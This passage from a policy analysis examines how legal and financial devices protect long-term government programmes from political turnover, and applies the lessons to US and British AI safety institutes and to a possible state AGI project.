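The new staff would need another ten years to catch up, which is longer than two presidential terms. NASA could recover some of the lost knowledge sooner by rehiring former employees, if they have not retired for good or settled into other jobs.

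## Legal and financial protections against political turnover

Congress cannot pass a law that a later Congress cannot repeal, though it has tried to make repeal harder. The Affordable Care Act of 2010, Barack Obama's health insurance law, created a board to limit spending on Medicare, the health program for older Americans. Under the law, Congress could abolish the board only in 2017, and only with the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house. Congress missed that deadline but abolished the board, which had never had any members, in February 2018. It did so through an ordinary budget law that passed the House by 240 votes to 186, 21 votes short of three-fifths of the members.

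A government that wants a program to last 20 years needs companies, scientists and other countries to rely on it, but they know that a later government can cancel or change it. Researchers call this a commitment problem. Legal and financial protections can make either step slower, more expensive or more embarrassing, but they won't stop a later government that wants it badly enough.

### Why politicians limit their own agencies

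The political scientist Terry Moe explained in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) why politicians protect agencies even when this limits their own control. A group that wins power controls an agency only until it loses an election, and its opponents then inherit whatever discretion the agency has. The group therefore writes detailed instructions, deadlines and job qualifications into law, although these restrict its own officials too. Opponents usually have enough votes to demand compromises, and they ask for procedures that slow the agency down or give them influence over it later. An agency designed this way may last for decades without doing its job well.

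Eric Patashnik, another political scientist, puts more weight on what happens after a law passes. He told Matt Grossmann on a Niskanen Center podcast that reforms last when they create organized supporters and lead companies or consumers to make investments that are hard to reverse. His book *Reforms at Risk* gives airline deregulation as an example. After Congress stopped regulating fares and routes in 1978, airlines rebuilt their networks around hubs, and the agency that had set fares shut down. By contrast, the tax reform of 1986 removed many special deductions but left in place the lobbyists and committees that had created them, and Congress soon began adding deductions again.

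Patashnik also told Grossmann that a policy is likely to run into trouble if it spreads its benefits thinly and imposes large short-term losses on a few groups. Safety rules often do this, because everyone gains a little from preventing an accident while one contractor or program office bears the delay. Supporters and investments are therefore more likely to protect a program's budget than its safety rules.

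Governments commonly use eight devices to make a program harder to change.

| Device | Obstacle to change | Way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute instead of executive order | Repeal needs a new law | Stop the spending or dismiss the staff |
| Multi-year money or a trust fund | No annual vote | Cancel or freeze what remains |
| Fixed terms and removal protection | Leaders stay after an election | Challenge the protection in court |
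| Government corporation | Its own income and contracts | Appoint different directors |
| Termination payments | Cancelling costs money | Pay |
| Treaty or foreign partners | Damage to relations with other countries | Withdraw, or pay late |
| Private co-investment | Investors lobby for the program | End the government's share |
| Independent review board | Bad decisions become public | Leave its seats empty |

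### Statutes and long-term money

A statute is harder to undo than an executive order, and the 1984 law that preserved Reagan's order on naval reactors is a successful example. But a statute protects an agency much less when the president is willing to eliminate most of its programs and staff. President Kennedy set up the US Agency for International Development by executive order in 1961, and Congress gave it a basis in statute in 1998. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled most of its programs, dismissed nearly all its staff and moved the remaining work to the State Department, without first getting Congress to repeal the law.

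Programs with long-term funding don't depend on an annual vote. In 1956 Congress created the Highway Trust Fund to build the interstate highways with fuel taxes, and construction continued under eight presidents. When Nixon withheld some of the money in the early 1970s, a federal appeals court ruled that he could not. Stuart Kasdin found that social programs survive better when Congress funds them through the tax code or as entitlements, which are benefits that everyone who qualifies can claim. Both methods avoid annual appropriations, but neither is well suited to funding a laboratory.

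The Nuclear Waste Fund worked less well. From 1983, electricity companies paid it a tenth of a cent for every kilowatt-hour of nuclear power, and in return the Energy Department promised to start taking their used fuel in 1998. But the department can spend the fund's money only if Congress approves it each year. The Obama administration stopped work on the planned repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, and the fund now holds more than $40 billion. Courts have made the government pay the companies billions in damages for breaking its promise, but the country still has no repository for their fuel. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, by contrast, could spend without an annual vote until Congress took the money back.

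### Pocket rescissions

Since 2025 the Trump administration has cancelled some expiring funds without a vote of Congress. In a pocket rescission, the president asks Congress to cancel funds so late in the fiscal year that they expire before the Impoundment Control Act's 45-day withholding period ends. GAO, which explains the practice in *What is a “Pocket Rescission” and is It Legal?*, says it is illegal. *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending* (Freking, 2026) reports that Trump blocked $4.9 billion in foreign aid this way in 2025, in the first pocket rescission for nearly 50 years.

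A federal judge ordered the administration to commit $10.5 billion of expiring aid, including $4 billion that Trump had asked Congress to cancel. In *Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition* (2025), the Supreme Court let the administration withhold the $4 billion while the case continued. The money was due to expire four days later, so this temporary order largely decided the matter. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds*, a critical analysis from October 2026, notes that no court has accepted the administration's argument on its merits. The Supreme Court had shown some sympathy for a different argument, that private groups cannot sue to enforce spending laws.

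The second pocket rescission came on September 25, 2026, five days before the fiscal year ended and with the House away until after the election. Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump’s funding clawback* (2026) put the total at about $810 million; CBS News had reported nearly $1 billion. Four days later, GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) concluded that the president could not withhold the money past its expiry date. States, housing groups and education grantees sued, and by early October one judge had paused the deadline for $56 million in housing grants. The cancellation also covered two education programs for migrant families. Congress had established both in law and funded them despite the administration's wish to cut them, but they still lost $24.9 million, at least for now.

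It is still unclear who can enforce the Act. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that only the head of GAO can sue under it, according to Roll Call's *Court limits funding lawsuits to GAO* (2025). At the time, House Republicans were advancing a bill that would have cut GAO's funding by about $500 million and barred it from bringing such suits. Two weeks after the ruling, an order in the D.C. Circuit's *Global Health Council v. Trump* (2025) removed from the ruling a passage that would also have stopped grantees from suing under the general law on agency decisions.

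Pocket rescissions mainly weaken annual appropriations. A president cannot withhold money until it expires if it has no expiry date, so a project with $5 billion available until spent is safer than one that gets $1 billion a year for five years. Managers can protect the money further by signing contracts early, though that may commit them to a poor design. A freeze can also do harm long before the money expires. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities says the administration had been holding back the 2026 funds for months before it announced their cancellation.

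Congress has not closed the gap. In August 2026, Senate negotiators left limits on pocket rescissions out of a temporary spending bill, according to Roll Call's *Senate’s funding patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule* (2026). Senate Republican leader John Thune has said he expects the courts to make the final decision.

### Fixed terms after *Trump v. Slaughter*

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has five commissioners with seven-year terms. A president who had to wait for terms to end would need more than four years, on average, to replace a majority of three:

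3 × 7 ÷ 5 = 4.2 years

Federal Trade Commission commissioners often resign early, which usually shortens a new president's wait to replace them. But the wait depended on a law that allowed the president to remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying that keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

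On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three, that this protection was unconstitutional. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it. The FTC issues binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, all of which the Court counts as executive power. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that Congress had relied on when it created independent agencies. The Court called Congress's attempt to insulate agencies from the president "precisely the problem" and rejected Slaughter's argument that this reliance was a reason to keep the precedent.

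The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that members of dozens of similar bodies probably now serve at the president's pleasure. Agencies with a single head had less protection even before that decision. The Court struck down limits on removing the heads of the consumer finance agency in 2020 and the housing finance agency in 2021, according to Ballotpedia.

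The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is the main exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld the protection for its governors because of the bank's distinct history. The seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, so replacing a majority of four would take eight years if nobody left early. The bank also covers its own costs without an appropriation. The Court did not decide whether Trump had good enough cause to remove Governor Lisa Cook, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). The exception would be hard to copy for a later project because it rests on the bank's resemblance to national banks of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

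The Court also did not decide whether a president can directly remove lower-ranking officers whom department heads appoint. The answer could affect the director of Naval Reactors, whose term the two secretaries can shorten only if both agree.

According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress could also require a minimum number of members before an agency acts, or require votes from both parties, though either could slow or stop the agency. These rules restrain a president who wants an agency to act, but they help one who wants it to do nothing. For example, if a law bans a dangerous test until a board approves it, the test cannot go ahead after the president dismisses the board. But if the board can only object, dismissing it removes the objection.

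### Government corporations and review boards

The Tennessee Valley Authority is the best US example of a government corporation that outlasted its opponents. Franklin Roosevelt and Congress created it in 1933 to control floods and supply electricity. President Eisenhower disliked it, and later presidents considered selling some or all of it. But unlike the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, the TVA has its own income. Since 1959 its power business has paid for itself by selling electricity and borrowing, so Congress cannot close it simply by denying it an appropriation. The president still appoints its directors, and in 2025 Trump removed several of them, leaving the board without a quorum for months.

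A review board costs little, but it needs access to information and enough members for a quorum. In 2018 the Energy Department restricted what the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board could see at nuclear weapons sites. The following year, the board's supporters in Congress strengthened its right of access in a defense law. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews surveillance programs, lost its quorum in January 2025, when Trump dismissed its three Democratic members and left only one member. The law that created the board did not expressly protect its members from dismissal.

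After *Slaughter*, adding protection against dismissal might help only a board with little power. The Court accepted that some offices may have no executive power, so Congress may still be able to protect the members of a board that only inspects and reports. A board that can stop a project probably exercises executive power, in which case the president could dismiss its members.

### Penalties, treaties and partners

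Exit payments can save a program if they are large enough. Britain's Labour government ordered two aircraft carriers in 2008. Two years later the new Conservative prime minister, David Cameron, told Parliament that cancelling the second ship would cost more than building it, and Britain built both. Canada's Liberals faced a smaller bill when they won power in 1993. They immediately cancelled an order for military helicopters and paid close to C$500 million, roughly a tenth of the order's price. Germany's payments to its nuclear companies could not have deterred the 2011 decision, because nobody yet knew the amount.

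US agencies cannot easily promise large penalties for cancelling a contract. A standard federal contract lets the government stop work whenever it chooses. The government then pays for work already done and for shutdown costs, but not for the profits the contractor expected from the remaining work. The Antideficiency Act also makes it hard for agencies to promise payments that Congress has not funded.

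A treaty can further raise the cost of cancelling a program. Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde, a supersonic airliner, under a treaty with no exit clause. The Labour government elected in 1964 wanted to cancel the project, but its lawyers warned that France could claim heavy damages in an international court, so Britain stayed in. The ITER agreement protected the US contribution much less, and Congress cut that contribution to nothing a year after the United States signed.

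Private partners help most when they have their own money at stake and other uses for the result. SpaceX developed its crew capsule partly at its own expense and can also sell flights to private customers. The utilities backing the Clinch River reactor had promised a fixed sum, so taxpayers bore nearly all the cost increases. The utilities therefore lost little when the Senate refused to continue funding it.

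### Making federal awards easier to end

The government pays for much research and many demonstration projects through grants and cooperative agreements, which have been somewhat harder to end than contracts. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Comment RE*, an agency can currently end an award if the recipient breaks its terms or makes too little progress, or if Congress reduces the funding. It can end an award that no longer serves the program's goals only if the original terms expressly allowed this.

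The Trump administration has ended many awards anyway. Stone (2026) reports in *Ed. Dept. Would Have More Power to Cut Off Grants* that the Education Department alone stopped more than $2 billion of grants in 2025, and that courts often objected. In July 2026, a federal judge in Massachusetts barred the administration from using a change in its priorities as grounds for ending billions of dollars in grants, according to Gillies (2026) in *Federal Judge Rules Trump Administration Can Not Terminate Billions in Federal Grants*. Two months later, judges ruled against the Education Department over cancelled teacher-training grants and withheld research money (Lieberman, 2026, *Trump's Education Funding Maneuvers Were Illegal, Judges Rule*).

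The administration now wants to change the rules for ending grants. In *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), a proposal covering dozens of agencies, including NASA and the Energy Department, the Office of Management and Budget argues that weak oversight allowed earlier grants to pay for wasteful and politically motivated work. The proposal would let an agency end an award that did not serve its priorities or the national interest "as they exist at the time of the termination." The Federation of American Scientists objects that recipients could not appeal, even if they had hired staff and committed their own money for several years. *Education Department proposal would make it easier to end grants* (Modan, 2026) reports that the department made a similar proposal in August, which would let it end grants "for convenience."

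These rules would damage co-investment most. A company paying half the cost of a demonstration plant would have to assume that the next administration could withdraw the other half. The rules could also discourage foreign partners, because the government-wide proposal would prohibit much international collaboration under federal awards.

Congress has blocked that proposal, but only until December 11, 2026. Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026) reports that the temporary spending law containing the block passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48. In mid-November, Congress had still not decided whether to extend the block, according to Federal News Network's *Congress needs to decide whether it’ll continue to block the administration’s planned* (2026).

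### When protection does harm

Protection can keep a bad program going. The Concorde treaty committed Britain to an aircraft that only the British and French national airlines bought. A later government may also have better information than the founders had, as the Senate did about electricity demand when it ended Clinch River. This is a good reason not to make a whole technology program permanent, but it matters less for safety rules. A law could let any later government close a project but make it hard to run the project without its safety tests.

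Insulation can also weaken democratic control. In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court argued that voters can hold the president responsible only if the president controls the people who carry out the law. It added that agencies independent of the president often come to depend more on Congress. But Congress gave these agencies broad powers on the understanding that they would be independent, and they keep those powers after losing their independence. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, noted that Congress might now need a veto-proof majority to take the powers back.

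Unusual protection may also provoke opponents. The Medicare board was one of the most heavily protected parts of the Affordable Care Act, and it lasted less than eight years. Patashnik told Grossmann that laws passed mainly by one party are more likely to be repealed than laws with the same total support from both parties. Support from the other party therefore probably protects a program better than a procedural barrier does, although a founder who expects to lose power may not have time to win that support.

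### Permanence or a review date

A review date suits a program whose founders are unsure what it should do. In 1957 Congress limited the nuclear industry's liability for accidents, but only for ten years, because it expected private insurance to develop. It has since renewed the law several times, most recently in 2024 for another 40 years, and changed the liability amounts as it learned more. The industry had a strong interest in each renewal. Patashnik advises short time limits for programs that will quickly gain such supporters, and at least a decade for programs with scattered beneficiaries.

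Even well-connected programs can lapse. In 2015 Congress let the lending authority of the Export-Import Bank, which finances purchases of American exports, expire for five months despite support from large manufacturers. Each renewal adds a risk of this kind. Suppose Congress has a 90 percent chance of renewing a program whenever its authority expires. Over 20 years, a program with five-year terms needs three renewals, while one with a ten-year term needs only one:

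0.9³ ≈ 0.73

0.9¹ = 0.90

Congress can avoid most of that risk by requiring a review without setting an expiry date for the program, so that the program continues unless Congress changes it. But Congress may then ignore the review.

It makes sense for safety rules to treat powers and technical standards differently. The law on naval reactors sets no end date for the director's authority but leaves the director to write and revise the standards. Standards for a new technology need more frequent revision because the first ones will rest on little experience. But if the authority to stop unsafe work also expired every few years, opponents could remove it by delaying a vote.

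## Government AI policy in the United States and Britain since 2023

The United States and Britain both set up AI safety institutes in November 2023, and in both countries another party took power within fifteen months. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's main order on AI on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, but his administration kept the American institute under a new name. Britain's Labour government also kept its institute, but it cancelled a supercomputer project in Edinburgh and restored it ten months later.

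| Episode | Date | Result | Did a new government decide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting duty for AI companies | January 2025 | Reversal, by termination | Yes |
| US AI Safety Institute | June 2025 | Restructuring | Yes |
| US testing of new models before release | June 2026 | Restructuring | No |
| Pentagon's acceptance of Anthropic's limits | March 2026 | Reversal | No |
| British AI Safety Institute | July 2024 onward | Continuity, with a new name and narrower focus | Yes |
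| Edinburgh supercomputer cancelled | August 2024 | Reversal, by termination | Yes |
| Edinburgh supercomputer restored | June 2025 | Reversal, by revival | No |

### Biden's order and its revocation

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which Biden issued on October 30, 2023, gave federal agencies more than a hundred tasks. Its main requirement for companies relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defense. A company had to report to the Commerce Department if it trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which was more than any known model had used at the time. The report had to cover the training, the company's security measures and the results of its safety tests. The company did not have to hand over the model, and the order gave the government no power to stop a release.

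Trump's revocation was enough to end the reporting duty because the Commerce Department had not finished its reporting regulation when Biden left office. The department had proposed the regulation, which would have required quarterly reports, in September 2024.

Agencies had already completed much of the other work. The Biden White House said in October 2024 that they had finished more than 100 tasks on time, and revoking the order could not withdraw the guidance they had published. Three days after the revocation, Trump signed a second order that required three of his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). Agencies then had to suspend or change whatever conflicted with the new policy.

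The rules for the government's own use of AI changed less. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced Biden's instructions to agencies, but each agency kept a chief AI officer and still had to test high-risk systems before using them. A 2020 law required such guidance, which probably helps explain why the new administration rewrote it instead of dropping it.

### The American institute under three names

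Biden's commerce secretary created the AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory that develops measurements and technical standards. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did not establish the institute, so revoking the order did not close it, but no statute protected the institute either.

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the U.S. AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute then tested models jointly with its British counterpart and set up a group of government experts to study AI's risks to national security.

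On June 3, 2025, Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new center "pro-innovation, pro-science." Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that it would focus more on commercial AI's potential while continuing to evaluate safety and vulnerabilities. NIST (2025) said the center would remain part of the agency and serve as industry's main government contact for testing.

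An advocacy group that favors AI safeguards saw the change as mostly cosmetic. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, called it a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name." The testing work supports this view. OpenAI and Anthropic were still working with the center in September 2025, and the group of government experts had grown to include more than 10 agencies by May 2026, according to NIST. But the change was also a restructuring, because the mission dropped the word "safety" too, and the center concentrated on threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

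The center's problems in 2026 came more from staffing than from the new mission. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, says a new director lost the job within days of being hired in April. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). The center also stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

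By late October the center had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence." Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings the industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen, but the center was publishing none of its findings, which would make it hard to show that they were independent.

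Funding has been the most stable part of the arrangement. Congress allowed up to $10 million for the institute in 2024, and the center's allocation is still $10 million a year. The Associated Press puts this at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies a British budget of around $80 million. Some of the center's work can continue through partners. In October, Scale AI published a test of the risks that AI models pose in chemistry, the first from its partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

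### Testing frontier models in 2026

Less than 18 months after it revoked Biden's order, the Trump administration began asking for early access to frontier models, the most capable AI systems. Anthropic's new model Mythos was strikingly good at finding security flaws in software, and officials worried about what attackers could do with such models.

Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI in May 2026 but withdrew it. According to The Washington Times (2026), he said he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and worried that it could hold back the American lead over China. The administration had also considered mandatory reviews, the Miami Herald reported. On June 2 Trump signed a version that invites companies to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

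Accounts differ on how much the executive order changed before it was signed. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) says that an earlier draft asked for a 90-day review period. Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) found the signed order nearly identical to a draft that leaked on May 22. Both can be right if the review period was one of the few changes, or if the 90-day draft was older than the leaked one.

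Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, describes the June order as a sharp change of course. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) emphasizes continuity more, because federal policy had relied mainly on voluntary testing under both Biden and Trump. It also notes that some of the June order's tasks resemble those in the order Trump had revoked. The White House's fact sheet for the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), still praised Trump for eliminating Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies."

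The June order reflected a large change in the administration's attitude but made little difference to companies' legal duties. Under Biden, companies had to report the results of their own tests but could choose whether to let the government test their models. The order expanded this voluntary testing without bringing back compulsory reports, and it expressly ruled out licensing.

The order also moved much of the responsibility away from NIST. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects military networks, leads work on a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. The order depended on existing appropriations, and the Congressional Research Service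 pointed out that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the office it was supposed to set up to share information about AI-related security flaws.

On June 12, ten days after signing the voluntary order, the administration turned to compulsion when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg Government 2026) reported that Anthropic cut off every customer to make sure it complied. The department relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026), a legal analysis published three days later, found the department's authority plausible but the facts unclear. The restriction did not keep Anthropic's strongest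 models off the market for long, since a later version, Fable 5.2, was publicly available in November.

The administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed a safety accord. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) says that the accord includes independent audits and that Trump planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety. Trump called the arrangement "tremendous self-policing," but by early November his administration had not said how it would check whether the companies were complying.

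Within four months, and without an election, the same administration asked for voluntary reviews, forced a company to withdraw two models, and then asked the industry to police itself. The export-control letter shows that the government can restrict a model quickly without a licensing law. But officials had published no test for when they would do so, so the decision depends heavily on who holds office and what concerns them at the time.

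### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerned limits the company had placed on its own product. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans." In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. The Pentagon was already using Claude under the older terms, so this was a reversal within one administration.

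Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events from the later court opinion. On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms, and it refused on February 26. On March 3 he determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk." On March 6 the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days, by September 2.

On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the decision by two votes to one. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk under a 2018 procurement law. It accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models' behavior could itself endanger the military. In August, however, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

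On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on November 20 that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling stands until the full court acts.

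The Pentagon has a reasonable case for not letting a supplier decide which lawful operations it may carry out, but it could have acted on that concern by buying from another company. The designation went further by covering contractors' use of Claude in the department's systems. CCIA, a technology trade group, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk.

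Other developers now have a reason to avoid such limits or to give them up when the government objects. But Anthropic's limits concerned how the military used a finished model, so the dispute is weaker evidence of how a government would treat a developer that insisted on more testing before releasing a model.

### Britain's institute and the Edinburgh supercomputer

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced Britain's AI Safety Institute at an international summit in November 2023. It grew out of a taskforce the government had set up earlier that year with £100 million. Labour kept the institute after winning the July 2024 election. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Ian Hogarth,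 whom the Conservatives had chosen to lead the taskforce, was still the institute's chair.

The British institute was still publishing tests of AI models at the end of 2026, after its American counterpart had stopped. Its larger budget and steadier leadership explain the difference better than legal protection does, because it had no statute of its own when the government changed or when Kyle renamed it. British ministers also replace far fewer officials after an election than a US president does, so most of the people who ran the tests could stay.

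Sunak's government had also promised £800 million for a supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh, which ministers expected to be about 50 times as powerful as Britain's best existing machine. In August 2024, a month after taking office, Labour cancelled the project along with £500 million for other AI computing. Labour ministers said the Conservatives had announced the projects without setting aside the money. The university had already spent £31 million on a building for the computer.

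In June 2025 the Labour government promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, reviving a project it had cancelled. The change of government at least partly explains the cancellation, but it does not explain the revival, which came under the same government. By the time of the revival, Labour had adopted a plan to expand public computing for AI twentyfold by 2030, and leaving the site empty would have been hard to reconcile with that plan.

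The supercomputer was easier to cancel than the institute because most of the money for it had not yet been spent. Cancelling it freed hundreds of millions of pounds for other uses, while closing the institute would have saved much less and broken up a team that was already producing results. The supercomputer could also be revived faster than a disbanded testing team could be replaced, because the university still had its building and specialists.

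## Whether a state AGI project could keep a stable safety strategy

The AI institutes in Washington and London test models that companies have built, whereas a state AGI project would own or direct the models. A change of government would therefore give new leaders control of both the models and the rules for using them safely. By early December 2026 the US government had not announced such a project, but several people had proposed or predicted one.

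### The proposals

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a program to develop AGI, modeled on the Manhattan Project. It also wanted Congress to authorize multiyear contracts with AI companies. Those contracts would give the companies some protection if a later government changed course, but would not protect any safety rules.

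In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) prefer the Apollo program to the Manhattan Project as a model because Apollo was public and civilian. They estimate that each program cost about 0.4 percent of the US economy per year, equivalent to $100 billion today. They present their plan as a way to achieve the Trump administration's aims and do not discuss what later presidents might do with it. Apollo is an awkward model for continuity because its funding was falling before the first Moon landing.

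In "The Project," part IV of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would take charge of AGI by 2027 or 2028, "regardless of the Administration." He expected AI to be rapidly improving itself by 2028 or 2029 and to far surpass people by 2030. On those dates, a new president would take office in the middle of the most dangerous period. Aschenbrenner suggested that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, but he did not say how their strategy would continue under a new president.

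The most detailed safety plan, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts the power to approve or refuse the training of larger models. The board would resemble the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose members need Senate confirmation and cannot all come from one party. The paper notes that Trump reversed Biden's AI order but doesn't consider what a later president could do to the board.

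In 2026 politicians and executives debated whether the government should own shares in AI companies, a smaller step than nationalizing them. Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, days after Senator Bernie Sanders had made a similar case, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for leading AI companies to give 5 percent of their equity to public funds. By October Trump had ruled out nationalizing the companies but was still considering stakes, according to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). Others want the companies nationalized, including Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*.

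Trump defended the idea of a 5 percent government stake in the company by citing the profit on the government's 10 percent stake in Intel, not any influence over safety. The next administration would inherit any shares and could sell them or use them to pressure the company. The stake alone would not give either administration control of the company's safety policy.

### The argument for expecting instability

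The worry about changes of government rests on four claims:

1. The project, or the systems it builds, will outlast the administration that starts it.
2. Keeping the systems safe requires continuity for that whole time.
3. New leaders tend to alter the strategies they inherit.
4. The available legal and financial protections will not stop them.

### If AGI arrives before January 2029

Trump cannot be elected again, so a new president will take office on January 20, 2029, even if the Republicans win. A project that began in 2027 might finish before then. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

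Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot fully check this estimate because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

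METR also measures time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. The 26 months from then to January 2029 would allow about 7.2 doublings:

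27 × 2^7.2 ≈ 4,000 hours

That is about two years of full-time work. But the trend may not continue, and METR's tasks are mostly software problems with easily checked answers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the forecast horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's rate. If the same gap applied here, models would reach two-year tasks in mid-2030, well into the next president's term. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon was growing more slowly than the trend, so models could take even longer to reach them.

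The forecasts for 2027 also assume that nobody deliberately slows down, but a serious safety strategy would slow the project. Hastings-Woodhouse expects pauses would probably be necessary, because nobody yet knows how to make a complete safety case for a model much stronger than today's. The more strictly a project tested its models, the more likely it would still be unfinished at the 2029 transition.

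Finishing early would not avoid the problem, because the next president would inherit the finished system. Harry Truman knew almost nothing about the Manhattan Project as vice president, and it was almost complete when he became president in April 1945. The first test took place in July, and the United States bombed Hiroshima in August. Truman largely followed existing plans, so a new president does not always change course, but he still had to make the most important decisions about a project in which he had played no part.

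Rebecca Gibbons argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray. The differences between AI and nuclear weapons make it more important who inherits a state AGI project. A trained model is software that its owners can copy, retrain and put to new uses every day. A president who inherited one could remove its restrictions, let it act with less supervision, or use it to build the next model. The systems will outlast their founders whether AGI comes early or late, unless the founders shut them down first.

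### What has to last, and what a new government should fix

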